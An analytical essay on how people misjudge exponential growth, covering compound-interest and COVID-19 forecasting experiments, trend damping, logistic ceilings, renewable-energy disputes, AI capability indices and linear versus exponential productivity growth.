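In the main experiment, students in Berlin named the most likely final price of the same asset, starting from 100. The correct answer is about 10, but 87 percent of the students answered too high, and half said more than 120. Another group faced the choice in five rounds and saw a sample result after each one, yet 86 percent overestimated the median in the last round. The bias fell sharply in a version where the researchers worked through the first two periods for the participants.

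The mistake is consistent with adding percentages instead of multiplying. A person who starts at 100 and adds an average of 5 points twelve times expects 160. The same habit led 89 percent of people to underestimate the most likely price of an asset that gained either 80 or 10 percent each period. When the possible gains were only 7.5 and 2.5 percent, people judged the most likely price fairly well. People who neglect compounding can also expect far too much growth when it is volatile, and telling them to raise their forecasts would then make the error worse.

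### From a stated rate to a forecast

All of these tasks specified how the money would grow. Levy and Tasoff assume in their model that interest rates are "certain and known to the agent", and McGowan and colleagues promised a 5 percent return with "no fees, charges or tricks". Even the random asset had fixed odds that the participants knew. Under those conditions, many people miscalculate compound growth, including some who have studied the subject, and they are too sure of their answers.

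Real pension savers don't know what their investments will earn. Someone who says that €1,000 will become €2,000 after 20 years at a guaranteed 5 percent has made a mistake that the compound interest formula can correct. Someone else who expects 3.5 percent a year and compounds it correctly gets €1,990, almost the same figure. Showing this second person the formula would change nothing, because the disagreement is about the rate. The household studies are a good reason to check a forecaster's arithmetic, but they don't show how to choose a growth rate when none is stated, or how to tell how long it will last.

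## COVID-19, where the growth was real and then slowed

Reported COVID-19 cases in the United States rose fivefold in the week to 27 March 2020, doubling about every three days. By mid-April, the total took more than eleven days to double. Researchers ran experiments throughout this period. In some, they gave people a growth rate and asked them to project the result, as in the studies of compound interest. In others, they asked people to predict the actual number of cases, which depended on a growth rate that could change.

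### Daily rates, doubling times and days gained

The 459 Swiss students in the experiment by Schonger and Sele also read that hand-washing and social distancing would slow the infection's growth from 26 to 9 percent a day. Each student saw either these daily rates or the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the number of days until there were a million cases. They also estimated how many cases the measures would prevent or how many days they would gain.

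The table shows the median answers and the percentage of students who underestimated the growth or, in the last column, the benefit of slowing it.

| Question and form of the growth | Without measures | With measures | Benefit of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, daily rate | 15,000 (90%) | 5,000 (65%) | 8,600 avoided (94%) |
| Cases after 30 days, doubling time | 256,000 (67%) | 15,000 (41%) | 82,000 avoided (87%) |
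| *Correct number of cases* | *1 million* | *13,000* | *985,000 avoided* |
| Days to a million cases, daily rate | 30 (42%) | 90 (54%) | 60 gained (44%) |
| Days to a million cases, doubling time | 30 (21%) | 80 (28%) | 50 gained (36%) |
| *Correct number of days* | *30* | *80* | *50 gained* |

Doubling times help because people can count doublings instead of calculating a power. Doubling the initial 974 cases ten times is tedious but possible without a calculator. Even so, two-thirds of these students answered too low, and their median answer was about a quarter of the correct number.

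Asking for the number of days also helps. A student can keep doubling from about 1,000 until the total reaches a million, and miscounting by one doubling changes the answer by only three days, whereas it would halve or double the number of cases. But this smaller error can't be the whole explanation. The median answer of 15,000 cases implies growth of about 9.5 percent a day. At that rate, reaching a million cases would take 76 days, yet the students asked for the number of days said 30. They weren't just choosing a month as a round figure, because they said 80 or 90 days when the growth was slower.

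The percentages make the time question look somewhat better than it is. A student who answers exactly 30 days counts as unbiased, while hardly anyone will answer exactly 999,253 cases. Some of the students counted as unbiased also overestimated how fast the infection would spread. And when the growth was slow and stated as a daily rate, asking for the time reduced the share of biased students only from 65 to 54 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

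The students had particular trouble estimating how many cases the measures would prevent. Slowing the growth prevents nearly 99 percent of the cases. In the doubling-time group, the median answers were 256,000 cases without the measures and 15,000 with them, a difference of 241,000, but the median estimate of the cases avoided was only 82,000. Medians from separate questions need not subtract exactly, but Schonger and Sele also found that students underestimated the benefit by more than their errors about growth would explain.

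A government that wants people to understand its measures would therefore do better to talk about the 50 days they gain than about the cases they avoid. But talking about time gained suggests that the million cases will come anyway, and people may wonder what the extra time is for.

### Expecting the bias in other people

At the end of the experiment, the students saw the question about fast growth again and said how they thought most other participants had answered it. Among those who had estimated the number of cases, 83 percent of the group given daily rates and 91 percent of the group given doubling times thought that most others had underestimated it. As the table shows, 90 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second had underestimated it themselves.

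The question itself and the many media warnings about exponential growth at the time may have prompted some of this suspicion. Still, the students were right that others guessed too low. But knowing this doesn't tell you how much to raise your own guess. A student who suspected the bias and doubled a first guess of 15,000 would still have been too low by a factor of 33.

### A short lesson and its effect on opinion

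Lammers, Crusius and Gast, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested whether a few sentences of instruction would help. In their first experiment, described earlier, Americans underestimated the growth in cases over the past five days by 46 percent on average. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although they guessed higher numbers for the first three days. They seem to have thought the epidemic started out larger but grew more slowly.

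In the second experiment, some participants first read a warning that many people wrongly imagine the number of patients growing at a steady pace, when in fact it "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". Their guesses curved upwards more than those of the control group, and they supported social distancing more. Because the warning both corrected a mistake and supplied an alarming fact that the control group didn't have, it is hard to tell which part caused these differences.

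The third experiment dealt with this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Participants then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, and one group first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. That group's final estimates were 173 percent higher on average than the other participants', and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. Wagenaar's participants, by contrast, had gained nothing from forecasting year by year. The likely reason for the difference is that each step in the American experiment was exactly one doubling, and the participants knew it, so they only had to multiply by two.

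Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated most of this third experiment in November 2020 with 124 German students. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 three days later, and estimated the number for 9 April. One group could write down intermediate steps and also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days. Its estimates were on average 142 percent higher than the control group's.

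The effect on opinion was narrower than in the American study. Students who had received the help approved more of contact restrictions, but their views on masks, restaurant closures and teaching partly online did not differ significantly from those of other students. The one significant result had a P-value of about 0.04, which is modest evidence when four measures are tested. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10 to 15 percent of those respondents answered carelessly. Careless answers don't cancel out in a task like this, because a wildly high number raises an average far more than a very low one reduces it.

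Outside such experiments, the connection between forecasting and behaviour is weak. Banerjee and colleagues found that people with a larger prediction bias reported somewhat less hand-washing, mask-wearing and similar precautions, but the bias accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences between people in these behaviours. There is also little research on the bias in infectious diseases. Berg and colleagues searched five databases for such studies in January 2022, included 11 of 365 records, and considered these too varied to combine statistically.

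In the German experiment, the helpful instructions led to an answer of 1.6 million, which is 50,000 doubled five times. The confirmed American total on 10 April, a day after the date in the question, was 506,000. Students who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore have given an answer more than three times the confirmed total.

The lesson is still useful. The figure of 1.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what would have happened if the spread had continued as before, and people need such an estimate to judge whether restrictions are worthwhile. But a forecast of what will happen has to allow for the restrictions, and for people who stay at home because the numbers frighten them, or it will be too high.

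### Forecasting real case numbers

In the prediction task by Banerjee and colleagues, described earlier, 334 people from 43 countries earned money for accurately forecasting real weekly case counts from Germany, the United States, France and Spain. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42 percent of the growth in the first of the two forecast weeks. If cases had risen tenfold, that participant would have predicted a little less than a fourfold rise.

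The participants' forecasts accelerated. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the median increase in the fifth week was 2.9 times the increase in the fourth, while the typical participant expected it to be 1.6 times as large. A straight-line forecast would have made the two increases equal. For Germany, the typical forecast accelerated almost exactly as much as the real figures.

Participants from countries with at least 1,000 cases underestimated growth more than participants from countries with fewer than 100. One might have expected the reverse, since living with high inflation seems to have improved the Israelis' estimates in Keren's experiments. Banerjee and colleagues call the result perplexing and wonder whether people in the worst-hit countries were hoping the epidemic would end. Because the comparison is only between countries, the difference could also have a cause unrelated to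 the epidemic.

The researchers ran this experiment in March 2020 and needed known outcomes, so all the outbreaks they used were still growing fast. Anyone who expected a sharp slowdown within two weeks was bound to be wrong. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, asked about future dates and happened to do so just as the growth rate was changing.

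In late March, they showed American participants five weekly totals of confirmed cases in the United States: 68, 319, 2,183, 19,367 and, on 27 March, 96,968. The participants predicted the totals three, six and nine days later. In a second study, new and returning participants saw totals up to 7 April, the last two being 215,003 and 393,782, and again forecast nine days ahead. The table compares their average forecasts with the actual totals and with the projections of two simple rules. The linear rule repeats the average daily increase between the last two totals shown, and the exponential rule repeats the growth rate between them.

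| Date | Average forecast | Linear rule | Exponential rule | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 141,000 | 130,000 | 193,000 | 166,000 |
| 2 April | 207,000 | 163,000 | 386,000 | 248,000 |
| 5 April | 270,000 | 197,000 | 769,000 | 341,000 |
| 10 April | 476,000 | 483,000 | 533,000 | 506,000 |
| 13 April | 602,000 | 573,000 | 721,000 | 591,000 |
| 16 April | 752,000 | 662,000 | 976,000 | 678,000 |

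In the first study, about four in five of people's forecasts were too low, but the exponential rule did worse. For 30 March, the average forecast was 15 percent too low and the exponential was 17 percent too high. By 5 April, the average forecast was a fifth too low, while the exponential was more than double the actual total. Extending the exponential from 27 March to 16 April would have given 9.7 million, fourteen times the actual number.

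In the second study, the best forecast was the straight line, which stayed within 5 percent of the truth on all three dates. Cases were still rising by roughly 30,000 a day, but the daily increase had stopped growing. The average participant now expected too many cases for 13 and 16 April. (About half of the individual forecasts for these dates were still too low, so a minority with very high forecasts pulled the average up.)

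The participants probably did not foresee the slowdown. Fansher and colleagues later gave new participants the same two sets of numbers as data from a hypothetical country, which should have made it harder to use any knowledge of American lockdowns. Their forecasts followed much the same pattern, too low for the first set and, by the ninth day, too high on average for the second. People seem to have been responding to the trend in the numbers. If American cases had kept doubling every three days, the forecasts from late March would have been far too low, and nothing suggests that the participants would have known to raise them.

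The sample also needs some caution, because the researchers excluded 400 of the first study's 1,198 participants for predicting that a cumulative total would fall, which is impossible. They also removed forecasts more than ten times as high as the last total shown. The averages therefore describe people who understood the task and didn't expect extreme growth.

### Numbers instead of curves

Both research teams found that people forecast better from numbers than from a graph. Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the weekly counts as numbers or as a graph, and those who saw numbers underestimated the growth less. In the American studies, the average forecast for 5 April was 281,000 from a table and 263,000 from a line graph, while the actual total was 341,000.

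Ten days later, the table led to lower forecasts than the graph. For 16 April, participants predicted 718,000 from a table and 807,000 from a graph, and the actual total was 678,000. Forecasts from the table were closer both times, so the table did more than make people expect bigger numbers. Simply raising forecasts would have improved accuracy in March but reduced it in April.

The reason for the table's advantage is less clear. Fansher and colleagues suggest that people looking at a table may notice that the totals gain about one digit at each step, and then continue the pattern. But this would explain only the higher forecasts in the first study. A third group, which read the same figures in the text of a news article, did about as well as the table group in March but about as badly as the graph group in April, so seeing figures isn't enough by itself to produce the advantage. People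 who saw graphs were usually more confident in their forecasts, though not in every version of the experiment.

### Why the doubling time lengthened

A simple model of an epidemic shows why the growth rate of infections is not a constant. Let β be the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, s the share of the population that still is, and γ the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious. Infections then grow at the rate

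r = βs − γ

At the start, s is close to 1, so growth is exponential as long as β and γ stay the same. When people meet less often, wear masks or stay at home, β falls. As more of them become immune, s falls. Testing and isolating the sick can raise γ, because infectious people stop mixing with others sooner.

In the spring of 2020, immunity can have made little difference. The 678,000 confirmed cases on 16 April were about 0.2 percent of the American population. Suppose the true number of infections was ten times higher and an infectious period lasted five days. The drop in s would then have lengthened a doubling time of 3 days to about 3.1, when the confirmed total was actually taking more than eleven days to double. Most of the change must have come from behaviour and policy, and many states were introducing stay-at-home orders between the two American studies. (Confirmed cases also depend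 on how many people get tested, so their growth rate is only a rough guide to the growth of infections.)

Immunity would eventually have ended exponential growth even if nobody had changed their behaviour. If the American case total, 97,000 on 27 March, had kept doubling every three days, it would have exceeded the country's population around the beginning of May. Growth therefore had to slow within five weeks, but this calculation couldn't predict that it would slow within days. Forecasting that required a view about what governments and frightened people would do.

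### When a logarithmic graph helps

Many newspapers and websites drew case counts on logarithmic axes. *Is my visualization better than yours?* tested these graphs on 95 Lithuanian students of languages and computer science. Students who saw a logarithmic axis were far more likely to identify which of two countries a third would come to resemble. On that axis, an outbreak that starts later but grows at the same rate appears as a line parallel to the earlier one, while on an ordinary axis its curve stays low for so long that the outbreak looks milder.

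The logarithmic axis made it harder for the students to read from the graph what had already happened. With an ordinary axis, 86 percent correctly estimated one day's cases, 95 percent correctly said in which of two periods cases had increased more, and 93 percent correctly said whether the gap between two countries was widening. With a logarithmic axis, the figures were 42, 42 and 54 percent. About half of the students who saw the logarithmic axis took equal distances on it to mean equal increases in cases, although the later increase was much larger.

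The choice of axis depends on what the reader needs to know. An ordinary axis suits a hospital manager who wants to know how many more patients arrived this week, while a logarithmic axis suits someone who wants to know whether an outbreak is slowing. In mid-April, the American total was still climbing steeply in an almost straight line on an ordinary axis, but the line was visibly flattening on a logarithmic one.

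A logarithmic graph shows slowing growth as a bend in the line, but this only helps a forecaster who notices it. A person who extended a straight line through the last two points on 27 March would have forecast 769,000 cases for 5 April, the same as the exponential rule. The graph accounts for compounding but doesn't show whether it will continue.

Training can reduce the reading errors. After a short lesson with examples, the Lithuanian students had less difficulty with both kinds of axis. The computer scientists improved more than the language students, although they had done no better before the lesson. Professional training doesn't remove the problem entirely. An earlier study cited in *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that even working ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately with ordinary axes.

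### Experts, the public and the rest of 2020

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked for forecasts over a much longer period. In April 2020, they surveyed 2,086 members of the British public and 140 experts recruited through social media, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Participants estimated how many people in the country would catch COVID-19 and how many would die of it by the end of the year, as well as how many of every thousand people infected would die.

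| British outcome by the end of 2020 | Public, median | Experts, median | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20,000 | 30,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 250,000 | 4 million | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected | 40 | 9.5 | 11.8 |

The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, but their median forecast of deaths was only 40 percent of the actual number. Both groups were also overconfident. Participants gave ranges that were supposed to have a 75 percent chance of containing the true value, but for deaths, only 36 percent of the experts' ranges and 10 percent of the public's contained it. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did better than the rest, with a median forecast of 25,000 deaths, but not as well as the experts.

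These forecasts were too low, but linear thinking doesn't explain the error. Simple exponential growth was not a sensible standard for a year-end forecast, because a single infection that doubles every three days exceeds the British population of 67 million after 78 days, and the end of the year was almost nine months away. The experts, many of whom work with growth models professionally, had to guess how long restrictions would last, how people would behave once they ended, and whether there would be another wave. A lesson on compounding would have done little to improve those guesses.

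The public estimated far too few infections and far too high a death rate, as one would expect if people took the confirmed cases in the news for all infections. Someone who made that mistake could badly underestimate the size of the epidemic without misjudging its growth.

Over shorter periods, forecasts could be far too low. Recchia and colleagues describe a German survey from the middle of March 2020, in which people predicted the country's total COVID-19 deaths for the year. The actual total passed the median forecast 16 days later. The disease usually kills people weeks after they catch it, so most of those who died in those 16 days were already infected at the time of the survey, and slower growth afterwards could not have made the forecast correct. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from the same month, found that the public underestimated the scale and duration of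 the pandemic, and that healthcare workers did too, but by less.

People sometimes forecast better than formal models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two comparisons of short-term COVID-19 forecasts, one from Germany and Poland and the other from the United Kingdom. In both, human forecasters tended to predict cases better than the models did, but their combined forecasts of deaths were worse than the models' combined forecasts. The results were the same for self-declared experts alone. One plausible reason is that deaths follow largely from infections that have already happened, so a model can calculate them from earlier cases, while new cases depend on what people do next.

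## When a forecast below the exponential is correct

In late March 2020, ordinary Americans forecast COVID-19 cases better than an exponential rule did, although most of them probably didn't foresee why growth would slow. A forecast below the exponential can be correct for two reasons. Growth may slow before the forecast date, which makes the third premise of the argument from linear intuition false. Or the quantity that matters may not be growing exponentially, even though a closely related one is, which makes the second premise false.

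### Why people expect steep trends to weaken

Trend damping means forecasting that a trend will continue more weakly than it has so far. In many experiments, people's forecasts fall below a rising trend and above a falling one, even when the trend is a straight line. Ciccione and colleagues found hardly any such error when people extended straight lines through scatterplots, so the effect depends on the task. Someone who generally damps steep trends will also underestimate exponential growth, even if they understand compounding.

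Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations. One is under-adjustment, in which people start from the latest value, or from the average of the series, and don't move far enough from it. Another is that people pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen in the experiment. Harvey and Reimers favour the third, that people have adapted to a world in which growth usually reaches a limit, and so expect a steep trend to weaken.

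If under-adjustment were the only source of error, people would never overestimate a rising trend. They would move too little from the latest value and guess too low, though by less when the trend is flatter.

In the first experiment, 662 people acted as advisers to a company. They saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and clicked to predict the next eight. Every curve ended at the same height, but some were speeding up and others were levelling off. On most of the steeper curves, the forecasts fell further and further below the true continuation. On the flattest curves, they rose above it, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Noisier data made both errors larger.

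Two of the curves appeared in both versions of the experiment, once among mostly flatter curves and once among curves that were all accelerating. People made lower forecasts for these two curves when the others were mostly flatter. A second experiment used only straight lines and offered bonuses for accuracy. Its 243 participants made forecasts that were too steep for shallow lines and too shallow for steep ones.

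In the third experiment, each of 965 people saw only one graph, so they had no earlier graphs to average. They still damped the straight and accelerating trends, and still overshot a little on a curve that was levelling off. Drifting towards the average of what they had just seen therefore can't be the whole explanation for the earlier results.

These results are strong evidence against simple under-adjustment, though researchers have continued to use the idea. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) models trend damping as people starting from the average of recent values and adjusting too little. In a rising series that average lies below the latest value, so adjusting too little can't by itself produce forecasts above the trend. A theory could allow people to adjust too much as well as too little, but Harvey and Reimers point out that it would predict nothing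 until it specified when people do each.

The evidence for adaptation is less direct, because Harvey and Reimers did not measure the trends their participants had encountered. They rely on many examples of things that follow S-shaped curves, from animal populations and tumours to the spread of technologies. They also cite Keren's finding that Israelis who had lived with high inflation damped price rises less than Canadians did. Participants also overestimated shallow lines, so they may have been expecting growth at a familiar pace rather than a slowdown. For a series that doubles every few months, either expectation leads to a low forecast.

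Fansher and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that expecting exponential growth to slow may be a reasonable strategy. This habit can work well even when people can't foresee a slowdown, but it leads to mistakes when the growth is certain to continue, as in a savings account with a fixed rate.

### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

If real trends usually weaken, a formula that damps them should forecast better than one that doesn't. Researchers have tested this in forecasting competitions, where they hold back the latest values of many real time series and compare how well different methods predict them.

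One common method is exponential smoothing, a name that refers to how it weights past observations and has nothing to do with exponential growth. It estimates the current level of a series and the current change per period, b. The undamped version continues in a straight line, so it adds hb to the current level for a forecast h periods ahead. The damped version adds

(φ + φ² + ⋯ + φ^h)b

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.9, a forecast ten periods ahead adds 5.9 times b instead of 10 times b, and no forecast, however distant, adds more than 9 times b.

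Harvey and Reimers summarise the research on damping trends in forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie forecast the 1,001 series of the first large forecasting competition with and without damping the trend, and damping made the longer-range forecasts more accurate. A similar comparison on the 3,003 series of a later competition confirmed this. Other researchers improved an automatic forecasting system by adding rules for damping trends, including one to damp noisy series more.

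The undamped method in these comparisons extrapolated a straight line, and on average its trends were too steep. An exponential extrapolation of a rising series would have been higher still. This is good evidence that a forecaster who knows nothing else about a series should expect less change than the latest trend implies.

The competition results are weaker evidence about a trend that has already lasted for decades. The competition forecasts covered a few years at most, and damping might have improved them because real growth may slow down, as Harvey and Reimers suggest. It might also have helped because a trend measured over a few noisy periods may be partly due to luck that doesn't last, which would explain why noisy series need more damping. Luck matters much less in a record like Kurzweil's, which covers a century of computing. A forecast made in 1980 that damped the trend in computing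 power would have been too low by an enormous factor.

### How a ceiling stays hidden

The logistic curve is the simplest description of growth that runs into a limit. A quantity y changes at the rate

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

where K is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches K, that term shrinks towards 0 and growth stops. If the quantity starts far below the ceiling, and x is the value that pure exponential growth would have given it, then to a close approximation

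y = x/(1 + x/K)

Suppose that exponential growth would by now have brought the quantity to a tenth of its ceiling, K. The table shows the quantity over the next six doubling times, along with a straight line that starts at today's true value and rises at today's rate of increase. All values are shares of K.

| Doubling times from now | Exponential | Logistic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
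| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 6.40 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

At the start, the logistic value and its growth rate are both only 9 percent below those of the exponential, a difference that a little noise in the data would hide. The exponential forecast is nearly twice the true value after three doubling times and over seven times the true value after six.

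The straight line is too low throughout, but after six doubling times it is half the true value, a much smaller error than the exponential's. This comparison is slightly unfair to exponential forecasters, who could start from today's actual value and today's slightly lower growth rate. They would then forecast 0.60K after three doubling times, which is closer to the truth than the straight line, but 4.0K after six, which is still more than four times too high. Near a ceiling, compounding correctly therefore improves the forecast for a while, then makes it much worse than linear extrapolation.

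A forecaster doesn't need to know the ceiling precisely to say roughly when growth will slow. If K is ten times higher, everything in the table happens 3.3 doubling times later, which is less than seven years for a technology that doubles every two years. But the early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate it from other evidence.

### Wind and solar power to 2015

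A dispute about renewable energy shows how little we can learn from past data. In 2017 Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes found that logistic curves generally fitted the world's installed wind and solar capacity better than exponentials did. Their curves levelled off at little more than twice the capacity at the time. If they were right, wind and solar power could never replace fossil fuels.

In *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, a reply from the same year, Rypdal first objected to the method used to fit the curves. The usual method minimises squared errors in gigawatts, so the last few values, which are the largest, dominate the result. When Rypdal fitted solar capacity this way and added one new figure, for 2016, the logistic curve changed greatly. The new figure made almost no difference when he fitted the logarithms of the data instead.

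Rypdal then fitted both curves to the logarithms of combined wind and solar capacity from 1997 to 2015 and used each curve to simulate 100 histories with random market fluctuations. The two sets overlapped for the whole period, so either kind of growth could have produced the real record. He estimated that telling the two apart would take at least another decade of data. The ceiling was also uncertain, with a fair chance of being more than ten times the existing capacity.

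Hansen and colleagues had also reported a statistically significant fall in the growth rate. Rypdal replied that neighbouring years resemble each other, so 19 yearly figures might contain only about four independent observations, too few to establish a trend.

One of Rypdal's own arguments, a statistical comparison of the two curves, is weaker. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two, so the logistic always fits at least as well, and statisticians correct for this with criteria that penalise the extra number. Rypdal writes that these criteria favour the exponential whether one counts 19 independent observations or four. But with the errors he reports, his formulas favour the logistic for 19 observations and rate the two curves almost equally for four. His main conclusion, that the data can't show which curve is right, still holds, but it depends heavily on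 how many of the observations are independent.

The answer also depends on what is being measured. For consumption of wind and solar electricity, the fitted ceiling was about a hundred times the current level, and the two curves did not separate until two decades into the future. In Europe, wind capacity had grown more slowly than an exponential but showed no sign of a ceiling, and a quadratic fitted it almost perfectly. Rypdal suggests that global growth may have been faster because the technology was still spreading to new regions, in which case it could slow later without reaching a fixed limit.

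Within a decade, world capacity had passed the ceiling that Hansen and colleagues fitted, and it was still growing. They were wrong to infer a nearby limit from the shape of the curve. For the same reason, a good exponential fit to past growth isn't evidence that no limit is near. Rypdal concludes that statistics can't replace physical and economic modelling, which here would mean studying things like the electricity grid, the supply of materials and the cost of coping with calm or cloudy days.

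### Whether a successor will be ready

Kurzweil argues that when one technology reaches its ceiling, another takes over. This can happen, but whether overall growth is then exponential depends on how much higher each new ceiling is and how long each technology lasts.

The growth of any single technology doesn't show how fast a sequence of technologies will grow. If each technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and a new one takes over every ten years, the sequence as a whole doubles about every three years. If a new one takes over only every twenty years, the sequence doubles about every six. If each ceiling is higher by a fixed amount instead of a fixed multiple, the sequence grows linearly, even though every technology in it began by growing exponentially.

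Kurzweil counts four handovers from one computing technology to the next, but a long forecast may need several more, and each must arrive in time. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that three in a row will is only about 50 percent.

People also cite computing because successor technologies kept arriving, which makes it a favourable example. Passenger aircraft moved from propellers to jets, but airliners stopped getting much faster in the 1960s. Concorde, a supersonic successor, was expensive to run and made its last flight in 2003.

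A fair test would choose technologies by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. For example, it could include every technology whose performance grew exponentially from 1950 to 1970 and count how often a successor continued the trend at about the same rate. An advocate could support a forecast about a particular technology today by naming the expected successor, giving its current cost and performance, and saying when it should overtake the existing technology. Others could then check the successor's progress long before the forecast date. If the advocate expects only that some successor will appear, others have much less to check.

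### Two scales for the same AI systems

Progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, even when nobody disputes the data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 the group reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold every year.

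Both can be accurate descriptions of the same AI models, because the index works rather like a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind it, which places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. The approach resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. In the simplest version of that theory, a person of ability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with odds of

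e^(C − D)

Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies a person's odds of success on any given question by about 2.7. If their ability rises in equal steps, those odds rise exponentially.

Epoch chose the units of its index so that the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's task length. If that still holds, a steady rise of 14 points a year multiplies the task length after t years by

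2^(14t/5)

which is about sevenfold each year, or a doubling every 4.3 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to nearly 17 points a year. The two figures don't match exactly, but the conversion is only approximate and they need not cover the same period.

Someone who expects AI to improve as much in the next two years as it did in the last two may not hold the intuitive linear view that Kurzweil criticises. Whether they have left out compounding depends on what they expect to rise by equal amounts. If they mean something like Epoch's index, they expect another 28 points, and by the same conversion the task length will grow almost fiftyfold. If they expect the task length itself to rise by the same number of hours again, their forecast is far lower.

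The scale that matters depends on the decision. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. Suppose a company uses AI to do work that its staff would otherwise do, and the length of task the AI can complete, which METR measures, grows exponentially while Epoch's index rises steadily. The company's savings grow exponentially if they are proportional to task length, but linearly if each doubling of task length adds about the same amount. We can't tell from the index or task length alone which is closer to the truth.

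### Productivity that grows by addition

Kurzweil's claim is about technology as a whole. Economists often use total factor productivity, the part of economic output not explained by hours worked or capital equipment, as a rough measure of technology. Growth theory normally assumes that this productivity grows exponentially, but Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that it grows linearly.

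*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) develops the argument further. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was a gain of 2.5 percent at first, but only about 1.25 percent after 40 years and 1 percent after 60, because productivity itself had risen. Economists have long puzzled over the slowdown in productivity growth. On the additive view, the yearly gain never shrank, and economists were wrong to expect a constant percentage.

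Linear and exponential growth take a long time to tell apart at such low rates. At 2 percent a year, they differ by only 2 percent of the starting value after ten years. Jones and colleagues therefore compared ten-year forecasts from a linear and an exponential model over more than a century of American data. They initially gave the exponential model a weight of 90 percent and adjusted the weights as the results came in. The linear model's weight stayed around 10 percent until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100 percent. The linear model's typical error was 0.26 times the 1890 level, compared with 0.40 times for the exponential model.

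Jones and colleagues also found that the linear model made smaller errors in 22 of the 23 countries they examined. They name Ireland as the exception, but their table lists Greece. Across these countries, they estimate that the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's. Productivity in Taiwan and South Korea rose roughly in a straight line during their years of "miracle growth". The results for China were inconclusive.

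When productivity grows linearly, living standards rise faster than linearly, because companies invest in more equipment as productivity improves. If a third of national income goes to capital, output per hour is proportional to productivity raised to the power of 1.5, so it accelerates, but less than an exponential would.

The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, calls the evidence for the twentieth century compelling but objects that growth over several centuries has clearly been faster than linear. Philippon deals with this by letting the line become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In the American data, with productivity set to 1 in 1890, the estimated yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950.

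This is a serious limitation for long forecasts. A line that gets steeper every century or two begins to resemble an exponential. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their models could have predicted the change in the 1930s, and an American who extended the line in 1925 would have forecast far too little growth. The additive model may be the better guide until the next such change, but it can't predict when that will come.

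Another objection is that the linear model may fit better because of how it treats yearly fluctuations, rather than because of the shape of its trend. It assumes that fluctuations stay the same size in absolute terms, so they shrink as a percentage while productivity rises. American growth did become steadier after the Second World War, which fits that assumption. Jones and colleagues checked this by letting the size of the fluctuations change three times in both models, and the linear model still received nearly all the weight. It also does better in the comparison of typical errors, which depends much less on assumptions about fluctuations.

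The weight of nearly 100 percent comes from comparing only two models. Jones and colleagues write that they can reject the strong curvature of exponential growth, but not every model with a gentler curve. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they call growth "conditionally additive", which allows the yearly gain itself to change.

They also found that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions since 1992 fit the linear model better than the exponential one. These experts forecast below the old exponential trend and were more accurate as a result. This doesn't show that the forecasters think linearly, because they report an average percentage growth rate, and over ten years growth at a slightly lower rate looks almost the same as a straight line. They may have just lowered their estimates as new data came in.

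Kurzweil's model of computing assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge. Economists often assume more generally that the rate is proportional to A^φ, where A is productivity and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. With a constant number of researchers, growth is exponential if φ is 1 and linear if φ is 0. Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to 0 for the economy as a whole, which means that a constant number of researchers would produce roughly linear growth.

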